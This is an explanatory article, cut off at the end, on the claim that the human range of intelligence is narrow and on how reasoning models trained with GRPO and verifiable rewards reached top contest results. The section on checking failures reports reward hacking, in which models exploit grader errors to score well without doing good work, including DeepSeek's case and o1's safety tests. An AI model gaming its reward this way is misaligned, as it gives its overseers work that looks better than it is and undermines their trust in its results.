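# Reasoning Models in Competition Mathematics and Programming, and the Claim That the Human Range Is Narrow

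## The narrow-range claim and the contests used to test it

The narrow-range claim is that the gap in ability between the least and most capable humans is small. People often take it to imply that artificial intelligence (AI) will cross the human range quickly, so that a machine that matches the least capable person should soon surpass the most capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who writes about the risks of machines smarter than people, published the claim as a chart in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership in 2014.

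Language models at first seemed to refute the narrow-range claim. For several years the best of them stayed within the human range, even as new releases improved. They wrote better prose than many adults and could supply more facts than any person, yet they made mistakes in arithmetic that a careful twelve-year-old can do. In 2025 Yudkowsky himself conceded that he had misjudged how long crossing the human range would take. By then progress had sped up, at least in mathematics and programming. Between 2024 and 2026 a newer kind of language model, the reasoning model, went from middling results in contests in both fields to results ahead of the best human contestants. Language models are therefore both the usual evidence against a quick crossing and the most striking example of one. Which should count for more depends on what the claim originally meant, and the original texts support at least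 three readings.

### The chart and the argument behind it

Yudkowsky starts *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) from a line with "Village Idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. He argues that intelligence looks this way in daily life because humans are the only minds people deal with socially. He then draws a second line, on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are close together near the left and the rest of the line, to the right, is empty.

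Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He calls whatever genetic differences separate them "engine tweaks". The difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. He adds that a chimp could not tell the village idiot from Einstein.

Much of the essay is about the empty stretch on the right of the line. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain is poorly suited to science, since evolution fitted it for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He calculates that if having an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that sleeps eight hours a day has time for 5,760 of them in a month. No human comes close to that, so he argues that Einstein cannot be near the limit. He takes his example for the far right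 of the line from science fiction (a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet) and admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. He does not estimate how long an AI would need to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap between people who grew up on science fiction and people who did not. A simpler explanation is that the chart's line has no unit. Einstein and the village idiot are close together if the line measures how a brain is built, but far apart if it measures what a mind can get done in theoretical physics, where the village idiot is at zero along with the chimp and the mouse.

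In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) makes the question of time explicit. He reproduces a version of the chart and quotes a passage by Yudkowsky in which an "AI arrow" moves slowly up the scale past mice and chimpanzees, with AI still seeming dumb, and then goes from below the idiot to above Einstein "in the course of one month or some similarly short period". His caption says that building a machine with the general intelligence of a village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. He put it more bluntly in his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, where the village-idiot machine arrives after many years of hard work and AI is beyond the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

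The reasoning in the book is more careful than the talk. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative, since nobody has fixed units for any of its terms. He asks whether recalcitrance drops around human level and gives several ways it might. One key insight might elude programmers for decades, and the system that finally has it would jump from well below human level to well above. A system might combine specialised tricks with a general reasoner that improves unnoticed for years because the tricks still beat it. Once the reasoner overtook them, the whole system would start to improve at the reasoner's pace. Or a machine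 might reach roughly human level before it has read much, and then take in the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

From this, Bostrom concludes only that the difficulty of improving the first human-level AI is hard to predict and could be low in some circumstances, which is a much weaker claim than the caption's. He also expected an AI to gain from reading a library after it reached human level. Language models were trained on a large part of the internet before anyone compared them with people, so they already had much of that gain by the time of the comparison.

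### Three readings

Later disputes tend to run together three claims that these texts support to different degrees.

- The headroom reading: the human range is small beside what lies above it. This is most of what Yudkowsky argues in the 2008 essay.
- The brain-design reading: people's brains differ little from one another, compared with how much they differ from a chimpanzee's. This is the essay's argument for drawing the two men close together.
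- The quick-crossing reading: AI will pass from the bottom of the human range to the top in little time, or with little effort. This is Bostrom's caption and his talk.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, even if minds vastly better than Einstein's are possible, engineers could still take fifty years to get from a machine as capable as the village idiot to one as capable as Einstein, and another thousand to get much further.

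AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page by a research group that forecasts AI by studying past technological change, disputes what looks like the most persuasive step in the argument, the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the worst are far slower than the best. A brain-dead person often has much the same brain architecture as a living one, but that does not make it easy to raise a machine from the first level to the second. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this is no evidence that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Each human generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ noticeably in ability however hard it was to improve on the human brain. This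 seems right, and if so, the fact that people share structures such as the hippocampus is very weak evidence about how long engineers will need to take AI across the human range.

AI Impacts also separates two quantities that a single line on a chart does not distinguish: performance (how well a mind does at tasks people care about) and development effort (how hard it is to build a machine that does as well). The human range of performance looks wide to them. They cite a 1957 study of research laboratories, in which the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a sitting of the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics contest, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. They are unsure how much of such gaps comes from general ability and how much from training or drive. They also leave open how far above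 the human level performance can go, which is the question Yudkowsky cared about most.

Machine contest results can test the quick-crossing reading, but they show little about headroom and nothing about brain design, which is a matter for anatomists and geneticists. A machine that beats every human proves that some room exists above the best human, but a contest with a maximum score cannot measure how much. For the quick-crossing reading, a contest record supplies a date for each result, a task that nobody designed to favor machines, and a human scale with known people at the low and high ends. From these one can calculate a crossing time, the time between an AI system matching a stated low human level at a task and matching or passing the best humans at it.

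Two cautions apply even there. First, Bostrom's caption is about general intelligence, whereas a contest tests one skill, so AI could cross the human range quickly in programming but slowly in most other work. Second, by his fraction, the time needed to cover a fixed distance on a scale of ability is that distance multiplied by recalcitrance and divided by optimisation power. A short crossing time could mean that the distance is small or that improvement is easy, but it could equally mean that companies put in money, chips and researchers at a rate no earlier project had. A list of dates can show that the crossing took little time, but not that it took little effort.

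The quick-crossing reading matters more than the other two because it affects how much warning people would get. Bostrom points out that in the fastest scenarios there would hardly be time for word to get out, let alone for anybody to respond. In a scenario that lasts years, he expects laid-off workers to protest and governments to come under pressure for income guarantees or special taxes, all while the machines are still improving. Such a period would be turbulent, but people could watch mediocre systems fail in public and write rules for better ones. Yudkowsky's expectation is fairly clear from his late-2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, where he described a "fast" rise in capability as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A two-year crossing is therefore slow by the standard of the original argument, though it would give a legislature little time to act.

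### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing, before any reinforcement learning. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were base models with some further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

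A model that has to answer at once is like someone multiplying in their head. If it is asked for 347 × 286, it has to give the first digit of the answer before it has written down any working. A model that can write first can work out that 347 × 200 is 69,400, 347 × 80 is 27,760 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, and add these to get 99,242. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called a chain of thought. It stands in for the sheet of paper that Yudkowsky's struggling human lacks, and it gives the computer more steps in which to calculate, because every extra token means another run through the network.

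A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that many people used. Contest problems work well for both training these models and measuring the results, because a computer can often check the answers.

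### The contests and their human scales

Most of the results come from six contests. Three are for school pupils, one is for university students, and two are open to anyone skilled enough.

| Contest | Who takes part | The task | How people are ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | School pupils who did well in an earlier qualifying round | 15 problems in three hours; each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | One point per correct answer |
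| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Up to six pupils per country | Six problems over two days, with full written proofs | Up to 7 points per problem, 42 in all; medals by rank |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | Up to four pupils per country | Six programming problems over two days | Up to 100 points per problem, 600 in all; medals by rank |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) | University teams of three, with one computer per team | Usually 10 to 13 problems in five hours | Number of problems solved, then time taken |
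| Codeforces | Anyone with an internet connection | Frequent online rounds, mostly two to three hours long | An Elo-type rating, updated after each round |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals | About a dozen of the year's best on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, in each of two divisions | Algorithm problems in one division, a single long optimisation problem in the other | Points |

The contests differ in what they ask for and how they check it. The AIME grades only the final number, so a lucky guess or a shaky argument earns the same point as a proof. A typical entrant gets about five of the fifteen problems right. At the IMO, trained graders read every line, and an answer without an argument earns almost no credit. IMO medals depend on rank, with about half the contestants getting a medal and about one in twelve getting gold. The score needed for gold therefore changes with the difficulty of the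 paper. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so the meaning of "gold-medal level" varies somewhat from year to year.

In the programming contests, a computer runs each submitted program on test cases that the contestant cannot see, and the program has to give correct output within time and memory limits. The IOI gives partial credit for programs that handle only the easier cases. The ICPC gives no partial credit and adds penalty time for each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solves. AtCoder's optimisation division, which it calls the heuristic division, instead sets one problem that has no feasible exact solution, such as planning efficient routes for many robots at once. Contestants have hours to write a program whose solutions are as good as possible, but the best possible score is unknown.

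Codeforces needs a little mathematics. Its ratings descend from the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91. AI Impacts put a chess beginner at around 800 and the world champion at around 2800. With that gap of 2,000 points, the beginner would be expected to score roughly one point in every hundred thousand games.

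A Codeforces round has thousands of entrants and no individual games, so the site treats it as a large set of pairwise matches. It calculates each entrant's expected place by adding one to the sum of every other entrant's probability of finishing ahead. Someone rated 2000 facing a hundred entrants rated 1600, each with a 1 in 11 chance of finishing ahead, has an expected place of 1 + 100/11, or about tenth. The site then raises the ratings of people who finish higher than expected and lowers the rest. A rating of 2400 earns the title of grandmaster, and 3000 earns legendary grandmaster. The highest human ratings have been around 4000.

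Only differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 500 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a player at 3000 is not twice as good as one at 1500. A Codeforces rating cannot be compared with a chess rating, because the two pools of players never meet. A gap in ratings measures how reliably one person beats another, not how far apart they are in ability. A sprinter who wins every race by a hundredth of a second would end up rated far above a rival of almost the same speed. If a program beats every human in every round, any sufficiently high rating fits the results about equally well, so results against humans cannot determine its rating. A wide spread of human ratings therefore does not refute the headroom reading, and a machine rating far above 4000 would not measure the headroom either.

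The bottom of each scale matters as much as the top, but every percentile in the record is misleading there because contestants are a selected group. AIME entrants are roughly the top few per cent of pupils who sat the qualifying round, and most of those pupils already liked mathematics. Even the person who comes last at the IMO was one of the six best young mathematicians their country could find. The third of Putnam entrants who scored zero were mostly undergraduates who had volunteered to spend a day on very hard problems. A program at the tenth percentile on Codeforces beats only one rated entrant in ten, but most adults cannot write a working program and would solve no problems in any round. AI Impacts note the same selection in their own examples, where everyone compared was skilled enough to be in the field.

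A crossing time measured from the level of a weak contestant therefore starts well above the village idiot and omits the time machines took to get from the village idiot to that contestant. It may also end below Einstein, because the IMO and the IOI admit only people who have not yet started university, and even the hardest problem at either has a known solution that a very good teenager can find in a few hours.

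## How reasoning models are trained and why they think longer

Given a mathematics problem, a base model tends to produce a solution like one somebody might have posted online. Until 2024 the usual way to improve on this was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. In many reasoning tasks, however, a computer can check the outcome directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason reinforcement learning became central to systems such as o1.

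Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method the dominant way to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

Training a model against a verifier instead of on human solutions matters for the narrow-range claim because it takes human performance out of the training target. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on human solutions limits a model to the level of its examples. A verifier only compares an answer with a known result, whether or not a person could have found that answer in the time allowed. People still have to supply the problems and answers, but nothing in the reward itself would slow progress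 near the top of the human range.

### One training step

Suppose the training set contains the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" with the answer, 24, but no worked solution. The model writes a group of attempts, say eight. It chooses each token partly at random, so the eight chains of thought differ. Each attempt ends with a final answer in a box, where a short program can find it and compare it with 24. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the method in these terms.

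Say that two of the eight attempts reach 24. The other six go wrong in various ways. One of them factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies the exponents 3, 2 and 1, and answers 6. The average reward in the group is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The training program then works out an advantage for each attempt, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation:

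correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The advantages add up to zero. Correct attempts are rarer here, so each one counts for three times as much as a wrong one.

Finally, the program adjusts the network to make every token of the two correct attempts slightly more likely, given the question and the tokens before it, and every token of the six wrong attempts slightly less likely. This is crude, because the update may strengthen a false start in a correct attempt, or weaken nine good lines in a wrong attempt that contains only one slip. The method relies on averaging over a very large number of attempts, in which good steps appear more often in successes than in failures. The program then discards the attempts and repeats the process with new problems for thousands of steps.

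### The objective, and how it differs from PPO

Most published work uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next, and here it is the language model itself. Training adjusts the network to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t , 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i,t } ]

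- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network.
- E is the average over questions q from the training set and over groups of attempts at each question.
- G is the number of attempts in a group, o_i is the i-th attempt, and |o_i| is its length in tokens. Σ_i adds over the attempts and Σ_t over the tokens in an attempt.
- ρ_i,t is π_θ(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t) / π_old(o_i,t | q, o_i,<t). The top is the probability that the current network gives to the t-th token of attempt i, given the question and the earlier tokens. The bottom is the probability that the network gave to the same token when it wrote the attempt.
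- A_i is the advantage, (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G), where r_i is the reward of attempt i.
- clip leaves ρ alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. ε is a small number such as 0.2.
- D_i,t measures how far the current network has drifted from a reference model, usually the model from which training began. β sets how much the drift counts.

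The clipping limits how much the network can change from one batch of attempts. Suppose a token in a correct attempt had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it. With ε at 0.2, raising that probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further until the model has written new attempts. If the token came from a wrong attempt, lowering its probability below 0.24 would bring no further increase. Clipping matters when a program makes several updates from the same attempts. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in its experiments, because at the first update the current and old networks are the same and every ρ equals 1.

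The drift term estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The estimate is x − log x − 1, where x is π_ref/π_θ, the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current network's. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.25 and the current network gives it 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, which makes the amount subtracted less than 0.01, so the penalty on any one token is weak.

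GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training on human feedback. PPO uses the same clipped ratio but calculates the advantage with a value model, a second network of about the same size that predicts at each token how much reward the attempt will eventually receive. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead, so it needs no second network and saves a great deal of memory and computation. According to DeepSeek, this prediction is also especially hard with long chains of thought. The model may later retract what it has written, so a partial chain is poor evidence of whether the final answer will be right.

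PPO and GRPO also penalize drift differently. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer answer accumulates more penalties, which may discourage length. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective.

GRPO does not seem to train better models than well-tuned PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on its first reasoning models, compares the two on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but came close once the engineers tuned that setting. GRPO made training cheaper and easier to tune, but it did not produce the large gains. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had used GRPO on a small model, with a reward model scoring its attempts and a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt, and the model's score on MATH rose only from 46.8% to 51.7%.

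### Which problems give a signal

If the model's eight attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, every reward equals the group average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then has no effect on the network apart from any drift penalty, so the model learns about correctness only from groups with both successes and failures.

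If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

A training set therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and engineers have to keep finding harder problems or sample more attempts per problem. A problem that the model never solves is also useless, however often it comes up. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that this shortage of rewards is worst when a field or style of reasoning is new to the model. The base model has to succeed occasionally before this training can work, which is one reason reasoning models came after several years of ever larger base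 models.

Contest mathematics is unusually well suited to training reasoning models because it offers thousands of problems with known answers at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests up to international olympiads, and left out proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI released o1 without publishing its training algorithm and hid the raw chains of thought from users. DeepSeek published the first detailed account of such training in January 2025. Its engineers applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), without first showing it any worked solutions. They prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. They called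 the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

At the start of training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, the share of single attempts that were correct, was 15.6%, or about 2.3 of the 15 problems on a paper. The January 2025 preprint reported a final score of 71.0%, while a later revision and the version that Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* that September reported 77.9%. R1-Zero's score on a set of graduate-level science questions also rose between versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but its scores on MATH and two programming tests did not change. Both final AIME figures are more than four times the starting score, so the discrepancy does not affect the main finding.

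R1-Zero went from less than half of a typical entrant's score to more than twice it in a single training run. The run took only about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 graphics processors, and DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000 at rental prices. These figures exclude the much larger cost of the base model and the time the engineers spent working out what to do.

The model might have seen the problems before. The 2024 AIME took place in February 2024, and the base model's training text ran to July. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that shared a run of ten tokens with mathematics evaluation material, but it admits that the filter cannot catch paraphrases. Memorization still probably explains little of the gain, mainly because R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese national olympiad from later in 2024, too late to be in the base model's training text.

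Over the same run, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The most likely explanation is that a few early attempts happened to include a check of the working or a second approach, and training reinforced these habits. Such attempts succeed more often on hard problems, so they receive positive advantages. DeepSeek's engineers found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in the chains of thought during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Accuracy on level 5 problems, the hardest in MATH, rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels levelled off early.

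One chain of thought from the middle of training contains the words "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a striking moment in the model's development. It is weak evidence that the model had learned to check its work, because the base model was trained on text in which many people remark on their own flashes of insight. The counts of words and the scores on hard problems are better evidence. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down its anthropomorphic language after comments from peer reviewers, although the aha moment stayed in.

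R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the engineers went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of readable chains of thought. The resulting model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%. Next came training on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them correct chains of thought sampled from the model, and another round of reinforcement learning, after which the model scored 79.8%. This final round also used reward models based on preferences, because no program can check whether an answer is helpful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as dispensing with human feedback, which is true of R1-Zero but not of R1's final round.

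### Changes to the algorithm since

Researchers soon proposed fixes to GRPO, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO (both 2025) are among the best known. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) gives the full DAPO objective. DAPO keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, so that every group in the batch contributes to training. It also drops the drift penalty and sets the upper and lower clipping bounds separately.

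Separate bounds help because a single ε limits rare tokens much more than common ones. If ε is 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, even if it began the only approach that worked, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 because its bound is 1.08. *AgentMath* (2025) uses the higher upper bound so that training can reinforce rare tokens, and drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

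Dr. GRPO removes two divisions from the objective, one of which is by the attempt's length. In the original formula, a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens and a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens have the same advantage, but each token of the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages short failures more strongly than long ones, and the model may start to write needlessly long answers to problems it cannot solve. DAPO addresses the same imbalance by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

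Some of R1-Zero's growth in length could therefore come from the formula rather than from better reasoning. The objective published in *DeepSeek-R1* would not cause this bias, because it uses one ratio for each whole attempt and does not divide by length, but the code may differ from it in some details. Longer chains of thought are thus poor evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy rises too.

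Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through this quantity: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. The division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With one success in eight attempts, the successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65 in GRPO and +0.875 without the division.

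Recent work still follows the 2024 recipe closely. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with software tools, uses GRPO with a rule-based verifier and no drift penalty. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a language model on the board game Go, keeps the penalty. The companies with the strongest models publish much less about their methods, so it is hard to say how far the best systems have moved from GRPO.

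### Computation at answering time

A trained reasoning model can still do better if it uses more computation on each answer. Researchers call this computation test-time compute, and the simplest way to increase it is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. DeepSeek found that R1 writes less on easy tasks and more on hard ones, though it also writes more than it needs to on some simple questions.

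Another way is majority voting, in which the computer samples many answers to the same question and submits the most common one. Suppose seven attempts at an AIME problem give 73, 41, 73, 210, 73, 41 and 16. The computer submits 73, which may well be right even though it came up in fewer than half the attempts. Voting works because there is usually only one right answer, while mistakes can lead to many wrong ones.

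Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, so voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose every attempt at a problem gives either the right answer or the same wrong one. If single attempts are right 60% of the time, a vote of 5 is right about 68% of the time and a vote of 65 about 95%. If single attempts are right 40% of the time, a vote of 65 is right only about 5% of the time.

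The gain therefore depends on how good the model is to begin with, as results on the 2024 AIME show. The first three rows come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, and the last comes from DeepSeek's original preprint. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time, was not a reasoning model.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
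| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% |

Voting over sixty-four attempts by GPT-4o did far worse than a single attempt by o1-preview, so voting is no substitute for the training. Voting also requires attempts that can produce the same answer, such as a whole number. Written proofs are almost never identical, so the method does not carry over directly to olympiad problems.

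OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and used another trained model to choose among them, which raised the score to 93%. The same model scored 74%, 83% or 93% on the same exam, depending on how much computation it used for each problem. Anyone dating when a machine passed a human level has to specify that amount. The time machines took to cross the human range will look too short if the first score comes from single attempts and the last from the best of 1,000.

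OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two scatter plots of its accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per problem, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for answering. Accuracy climbs fairly smoothly in both, but the horizontal axes are logarithmic. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, the third doubling takes four times as much additional computation as the first. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing computation. If models cross the human range quickly, this growth may be part of the reason.

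The plots show that spending more on training and spending more on each answer both helped, but OpenAI gave no figures for the computation involved, so they don't show which gives more for the next dollar. In a comment on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the two axes probably cover very different amounts. A company can put tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into training a model that it will use for years, but it could never spend that much on one exam question.

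### Where the checking goes wrong

A verifier that checks only the final answer will sometimes reward bad reasoning. A blind guess on an AIME problem has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, but DeepSeek's training set for R1 also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with four to eight options. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question produce two correct answers on average. When exactly two are correct, each gets +1.73, the same reward as a sound solution in the example above. Rewards for lucky guesses are mostly noise, because different guesses will be correct the next time. A bad method that reliably gives the right answer on the training problems is worse, because every training step strengthens it and it may fail on other kinds of problems.

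Programming has the same weakness if the tests are poor. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but the sites' own test cases were not public, so it had an earlier language model write programs to generate tests. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions. A faulty program still earns full reward if it fails only on inputs the tests don't cover. Checkers can also reject correct answers. A program that compares answers character by character would mark 0.5 wrong if the stored answer were 1/2, and training would discourage correct work. DeepSeek used algebra software to compare mathematical answers when it selected chains of thought for R1.

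One possible remedy for bad reasoning is to score each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a second network that graded the steps. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after that token. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade either steps or answers because of reward hacking, in which training exploits a grader's errors to produce outputs that score well without being good. Thousands of training steps give many chances to find such errors.

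DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it used a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Where it had no reliable check, DeepSeek therefore ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps, compared with thousands for R1-Zero. OpenAI also reported reward hacking in its safety tests of o1. An exact check on a numerical answer is much harder to exploit, which is probably the main reason mathematics and programming improved so early. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* draws the same contrast between problems with a verifiable answer and human preferences about text, which are subjective.

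Training can make a model's attempts less diverse even when the verifier is perfect. Suppose that on a certain type of problem, algebra works 60% of the times the model tries it and drawing a diagram works 50% of the times. Training will shift the model towards algebra, and if this goes on long enough it will stop drawing diagrams, even on the few problems where only a diagram would work. Its eight attempts at a problem become more alike, so more groups are entirely right or entirely wrong, which gives the next training step less signal. Taking a vote also helps little if every attempt makes the same mistake. DAPO's higher upper bound helps to keep rare approaches in use. Dropping the drift penalty has a less certain effect, because it frees the model to find new approaches but also removes a force that pulls it back towards the variety of the base model. If a model loses enough diversity,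 it can become less likely to solve a hard problem in a hundred attempts even as it becomes more likely to solve a typical problem in one.

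## Whether the training adds ability or draws out what the base model had

If training can make a model less likely to solve a hard problem in a hundred attempts, its base model must already have been able to solve some of the same problems, though less reliably. Researchers disagree about how much of a reasoning model's ability was there beforehand, and the answer affects how fast models crossed the human range. If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do every time what it used to do once in fifty attempts, then the ability built up over years of pretraining (the training on text that produces a base model), the crossing began well before 2024, and the contest results only made it visible. If the training creates ability that the base model lacked, the short time between the contest results is closer to the true crossing time.

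If the training only draws out ability the base model already had, its gains should run out once the trained model reliably solves every problem the base model could occasionally solve. Further progress would then require a better base model.

### Pass@k

Most of the evidence compares a base model with its trained version at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

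pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The formula is unbiased. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ instead gives 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average. Researchers average the formula's results over all the problems in a test.

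Training can raise a model's pass@1 score while lowering its pass@k score at large k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 95% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems and no chance on the others. Its pass@1 rises from 1.9% to 72%, but its score with many attempts falls from nearly 95% to 80%.

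| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 72% |
| 8 | 14% | 80% |
| 64 | 69% | 80% |
| 256 | 94% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 92 attempts. In this example, training made the model much more useful, but also left it unable to solve 15% of the problems.

Only the trained model would do well in a contest, because a contestant submits one answer and nobody can pick the right one out of 256 attempts without some way to check them. Majority voting doesn't help much when right answers are this rare. GPT-4o, for example, scored 13.4% on the AIME with 64 votes. So large-k results give some evidence of where an ability came from, but little evidence of whether anyone could have used it.

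### Base models catch up

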